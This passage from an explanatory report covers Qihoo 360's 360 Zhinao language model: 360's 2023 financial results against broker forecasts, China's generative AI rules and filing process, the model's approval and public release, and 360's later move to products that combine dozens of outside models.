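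Even so, 360's market value had risen by far more than the model was earning. On 6 September the company was worth about 79 billion yuan, 32 billion more than at the start of the year. At its half-year rate, the model would have brought in 40 million yuan a year, so the increase in market value equalled about 800 years of that income. Current sales could not explain the increase, so investors must have expected the model's income to grow very quickly, AI to improve the rest of the business, or someone else to pay more for the shares.

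Zheshang Securities took the more optimistic view of the business. It revised its forecasts after the March demonstration, which it thought showed faster progress than it had expected, and kept its "buy" rating at a price of about 200 times forecast earnings for 2023. The average for three comparable companies was 117. 360's annual report for 2023 shows how far the forecasts missed:

| 2023, billion yuan | Zheshang's April forecast | Result |
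| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet advertising and services | 5.66 | 4.52 |
| Security and other | 2.37 | 1.77 |
| Total revenue | 11.27 | 9.06 |
| Net profit or loss | 0.68 | −0.49 |

Advertising was the largest disappointment. 360's advertising revenue fell by 4 percent, although the company wrote that it was using the model to produce advertisements and match them to users. Chinese internet advertising grew by 12.7 percent that year, according to the industry estimate 360 cited. The company blamed competition from video platforms for the fall, which might have been steeper without the model.

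The net loss of 492 million yuan was much smaller than the 2022 loss, partly because of one-off items. The government grants that 360 counted as one-off rose from 112 million to 350 million yuan. Without one-off items, the loss was 756 million yuan, still well below the 1.86 billion of the year before.

360 spent 3.10 billion yuan on research and development in 2023, about 34 percent of its revenue. The figure covers security as well as AI, and the company does not separate the two. 360 said this was roughly the same as in 2022, so it probably paid for much of the model's development by moving people and money from other research. The figure may not include purchases of computing equipment.

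The report's discussion of the business doesn't give the model's full-year income. The nearest figure is 138 million yuan from a group of internet products that includes paid memberships, up 66 percent on 2022. That was 1.5 percent of revenue, and some of it came from products without AI. A Chinese newspaper reviewing the accounts in May 2024 noted that total revenue was the lowest since the 2018 listing, and judged that the large model and the security business had limited ability to increase it.

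360's shares rose by 77 percent in a month, to 15.24 yuan on 25 November 2024, and again triggered the rule on abnormal trading. In its first notice, the company denied any connection with a popular investment theme. Three days later, it acknowledged investors' strong interest in AI applications and warned that consumer products built on 360 Zhinao had directly brought in no more than 2 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. That figure excludes sales to businesses and governments. The company lost 579 million yuan over the same nine months.

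## Regulatory clearance, public release and what became of the model

### The April draft and the July rules

When 360 announced its plans, China already regulated "deep synthesis", a category that includes machine-generated text and images, but it had no rules specifically for services like ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a draft of such rules on 11 April 2023, two weeks after Zhou showed the prototype. On 13 July the CAC and six other government bodies published the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which came into force on 15 August.

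The final rules were considerably easier on developers. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, list the changes, including these:

| Subject | Draft of 11 April | Interim Measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Quality of training data | Provider must guarantee it | Provider must take effective measures to improve it |
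| Unlawful output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months | Provider must correct the model, with no deadline |
| Users' real identities | Provider must verify them | No such requirement |
| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |

The change to the accuracy requirement mattered most for a model like 360's. Read literally, the draft would have put a provider in breach whenever its model gave a wrong answer, a standard no language model could have met.

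Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The April version had no such exemption and named development as well as use (Han Kun, 2023). Neither version defines "the public".

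### Did the exemption explain 360's limited tests?

360 had tested its model with enterprise users of its search engine in the spring, and in June it let individuals apply for a closed beta, as Li reported. The exemption can't have been the legal basis for starting either test, because the Measures took effect only on 15 August. At most, it covered the beta from then until the public release on 5 September, if the beta was still running.

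Even then, 360 could not have relied on it completely. Xie and Zhao (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, another Han Kun commentary, warned that a test version is not automatically exempt from the rules, especially once it has many users. They added that selling only to businesses does not guarantee an exemption either. If a business customer builds the model into a customer-service tool, for example, the public ends up using it.

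360 had reason to be careful before August, because the deep synthesis rules already required filings. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services and told their developers they lacked the necessary permits.

360 did not give regulation as its reason for limiting access, so its reasons can only be inferred. Caution about the regulator was probably one. The prototype's frequent wrong answers and the cost of running a large model for millions of people would have been others. Baidu also limited access to Ernie Bot, with a beta and waiting list that ended when the model was approved, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* (2023).

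### What a company submits, and to whom

Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Older rules apply the phrase to forums, chat rooms, livestreams and similar services. Xie and Zhao advise reading it broadly, since it may cover any service open to unspecified users, which would include a public chatbot.

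The security assessment covers staffing, internal rules, data security, account management and content review. For the algorithm filing, the company submits details of itself, its algorithm and its product through the CAC's online system, with a report assessing the algorithm's safety. The regulator has 30 working days to decide, but Xie and Zhao found that requests for more documents usually extended this to two or three months.

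A separate filing for large models grew out of the same article. Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes a later version of the procedure than the one 360 went through, so some details may differ:

1. The company reports to its provincial internet regulator and receives a filing form.
2. It assesses its own service and writes a security assessment report. It also prepares its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.
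3. It submits these documents with test accounts, some with its additional content filter and some without.
4. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company can change it and apply again.
5. The CAC reviews the documents and the model a second time and issues a filing number if both pass.

The two kinds of test account let reviewers compare what the model writes with what a user would see. A model that depends heavily on its filter would show a large difference.

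In practice the filing worked as a licence, although the Chinese word for it, 备案, normally means putting something on record, and the algorithm rules give a provider ten working days to file after it starts a service. Qian reported in September 2023 that companies needed clearance before they could release AI products to the public.

After clearance, the provider must still stop any unlawful output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can ask about the source, size and labelling of the training data and about how the algorithm works. If no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious.

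360 opened its service 54 days after the CAC published the Measures and three weeks after they took effect. If its application took the usual two or three months, 360 would have applied before the CAC published the final text, perhaps under the deep synthesis rules. This is an inference, because 360 has not published its application date.

### The releases of 31 August and 5 September

The first approvals became public on 31 August. Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* names eight organisations. Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Baichuan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were in Beijing, while SenseTime, MiniMax and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were in Shanghai. Fan (2023) lists the same eight in *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*.

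360 Zhinao opened to everyone on 5 September, the same day as iFlytek's Spark. Baidu's Ernie Bot had opened several days earlier and, Qian reports, had already attracted more than 6 million users. A January 2024 article from TMTPost dates 360's opening to 20 September. Qian was writing the day after the event, so 5 September is the better date, and 360 may have made a further announcement later in the month.

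### Was 360 in the "first batch"?

360's annual report for 2023 says 360 Zhinao was in the "first batch" (首批) to pass filing. Pandaily expressly excludes it from that batch, along with Spark and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen. The annual report is wrong if "first batch" means the eight organisations of 31 August.

The first batch may have included more than eight models. Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* counts 11 on the same day but names only some of the developers. Yicai Global's *Zheshang Securities* (2023), a summary of a broker's note from 1 September, says that eight had passed and that 360 Zhinao, Spark and Tongyi Qianwen would also open. Those three would bring the total to 11, but this could easily be a coincidence, because the summary does not say that they had passed, and other companies, including Tencent and Huawei, also had models.

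The CAC also kept separate lists for different types of filing, so a company could be in the first batch on one list and a later batch on another. Its first list of deep synthesis algorithms, from June 2023, had 41 entries, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* dates the next one to 1 September. 360's annual report does not give the date or type of the company's filing.

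TMTPost dates the second round of large-model approvals to 4 November. 360 probably passed shortly after the eight and used "first batch" loosely for everyone cleared before that round. Without a filing date, the claim remains unconfirmed.

### What clearance establishes

A filing number shows that the regulator accepted a company's documents and allowed it to open the service. Under the later procedure, it also shows that the model passed tests at two levels of government. It doesn't certify that the model's answers are correct, because the Measures call for providers to improve accuracy but set no minimum.

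Clearance also does not show that a service is safe for every use. Much of the Measures deals with forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, though they also cover discrimination, privacy and harm to health. A chatbot could refuse all questions on forbidden subjects and still give bad tax advice. The reports of the 2023 approvals include no test scores, so they do not show whether 360 had fixed the weakness on safety questions that SuperCLUE's testers found in July.

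China later wrote more precise requirements into a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. It supports the filing process and sets a test for a model's output before any filter:

Qualified rate = sampled answers with none of 31 listed risks ÷ all sampled answers ≥ 90%

A model can therefore pass with 100 risky answers in a sample of 1,000. Under the standard, developers should also not use a training data source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". To discourage developers from passing with models that refuse everything, the standard requires models to answer all questions except obviously extreme ones and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content. It still sets no percentage for accuracy.

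360's subsidiary Beijing Qihoo Technology helped draft the standard, along with Baidu, Alibaba, iFlytek and DeepSeek. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

Clearance has also become much more common. TechNode reported more than 180 approved models in August 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 filed services at the end of that year. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that use models filed by others had completed a simpler registration.

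### Search, browser and office tools

After the release, 360 built the model into its existing products. Its AI search engine uses retrieval to answer questions directly, as Zhou had described in May 2023. Its AI browser summarises and draws mind maps of long videos, papers and books. According to the annual report, the browser can read the science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem* within a minute.

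The office product was 360's clearest attempt to earn money from individuals. It charged a membership fee for more than 100 tools for pictures, writing, documents, video and templates. Huanqiu's *周鸿祎直播分享360AI会员战略* (2024) reports that Zhou set a first-year revenue target of 100 million yuan, about 1 percent of 360's 2023 revenue.

360 adapted the model for organisations in tax, medicine, insurance and government. It claimed that these versions were at least 95 percent accurate, but also reported that the tax model scored 75 percent on the registered tax agents' examination. Both could be true if customers' questions were much easier than the exam's. 360 does not explain how it measured the 95 percent, so the exam score is more useful, and users would still need to check the model's answers.

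### The open 7-billion-parameter models

On 12 April 2024, 360 published a 7-billion-parameter model that anyone could download and use commercially for free. One version could take in 360,000 tokens of text, a number Zhou admitted 360 chose mainly for luck. He equated it with 500,000 Chinese characters.

Updates followed in November 2024 and April 2025. 奇虎360's *360Zhinao3 (360智脑)* (2025), the company's project page, says that the third version kept the earlier design and was trained on another 700 billion tokens of better data. Its average score across 360's chosen tests rose from 70.6 to 74.8, ahead of Zhipu's GLM4-9B (73.1) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B (71.8). 360 ran these tests itself, but the results suggest that its researchers could still build a competitive small model two years after the prototype.

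In May 2024, 360 also modified Llama 3, an open model from the American company Meta, to handle longer text and released the result with "360Zhinao" in its name. The name therefore no longer meant that 360 had trained a model from scratch.

### From one model to more than 80

In August 2024, 360's AI assistant included models from 15 companies. TMTPost names 11 of them, including Baidu, Zhipu, Baichuan, SenseTime, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business. 360 was therefore using models from six of the eight organisations approved on 31 August 2023, some of them direct rivals.

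By June 2025 its main AI product was Nano AI, a search agent. An agent is a program that plans a task in several steps and uses tools to carry them out, such as a browser or a code generator, where a chatbot would simply reply. Liang Zhihui, the 360 vice-president in charge of Nano AI, said that it used more than 80 models. Huanqiu reports how he divided the work:

| Work | Models Liang named |
| --- | --- |
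| Advanced reasoning | DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 |
| Calling other tools | ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus |
| Fast search and translation | Small models trained by 360 |

Liang gave the most demanding work to outside models and kept 360's own for narrow, frequent tasks. This is a sensible way to control costs, because a small model is cheaper to run and a search service translates and searches constantly. In 2023, by contrast, the company presented 360 Zhinao as a general model suitable for every use.

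In June 2026, 360 presented Nano Work, an agent meant to deliver finished work. ITBear科技资讯's *360纳米Work亮相ISC大会，周鸿祎：让AI从“能答”到“能干”新跨越* (2026) reports that Zhou described the change as a move from AI that can answer questions to AI that can do the job. Zhou is also emphasizing security in public again. In an October 2026 interview, TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026), he called loss of control over AI inevitable and said an AI need not become conscious before it betrays people. In March 2023 he had said it was too early to worry about the risks. The new warning suits a company that sells security, though agents that act on a user's computer create dangers that a chatbot does not.

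### Is 360 Zhinao still in use?

360 still serves its own model to paying developers. On 30 November 2026 its platform offered a "virtual model" under the name SmartBrain API's *360zhinao-pro-qwen-plus*. The platform sends each request either to 360's model or to Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, depending on which it expects to do better, and charges for the one it used. The listing allows a direct comparison:

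| | 360's model | Alibaba's Qwen-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per million tokens of input | 2 yuan | 0.8 yuan |
| Price per million tokens of output | 5 yuan | 2 yuan |
| Total text it can handle | 32,192 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
| Recent speed | 31 tokens per second | 7 tokens per second |

360's model was faster, but it cost two and a half times as much and could handle only about a thirtieth as much text. Its recorded availability stayed above 99.5 percent over the weekend of 28 and 29 November, was mostly between 97 and 99 percent during working hours on Monday, and recovered that evening. The drop looks like strain from real business use, although the platform does not publish the number of requests.

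Pairing 360's models with outside ones had become normal on the platform. In April 2026, all three entries in its category for SmartBrain API's *360智脑* combined a 360 model with one from DeepSeek or Alibaba. One used 360's model first and switched to Qwen-Plus when 360 ran short of computing capacity. A newer entry, SmartBrain API's *360zhinao-turbo-doubao-seed-1-8* (2026), dated 8 May, has ByteDance's Doubao in its name, but at the end of November it listed only 360's model. The platform still offered a 360 Zhinao model for summarising search results.

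There is less evidence that 360 is still developing the model. The open release of April 2025 is the last clear sign of new training, because the 2026 entries could be new names for existing models. 360 may be training other models for internal use, but nothing on its platform suggests it is trying to match the leading Chinese models with one of its own.

### What the outside models say about the 2023 plan

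360 always planned to rely partly on outside developers. When it announced the partnership with Zhipu in May 2023, 360 Yifang Cloud described a "dual engine" of independent and joint development. That reliance later grew from one partner and a shared model to dozens of models that 360 had no part in building.

Zhou's plan to build products before the model was ready made this change easier, and the rules probably helped too. Under the Guangzhou guide, a company that uses an already filed model can register its product without submitting a security assessment report, so it no longer needs its own model to release a product to the public.

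The case for the other half of the plan, mastering the core technology, is weaker. Zhou had argued that a company without it would fail, yet by 2025 DeepSeek and Alibaba supplied the advanced reasoning in 360's main AI product. Training its own models probably taught 360's engineers how to judge and combine other companies' models, and it gave 360 a fallback if a supplier raised prices or withdrew. But 360 might have gained most of these benefits from small models alone.
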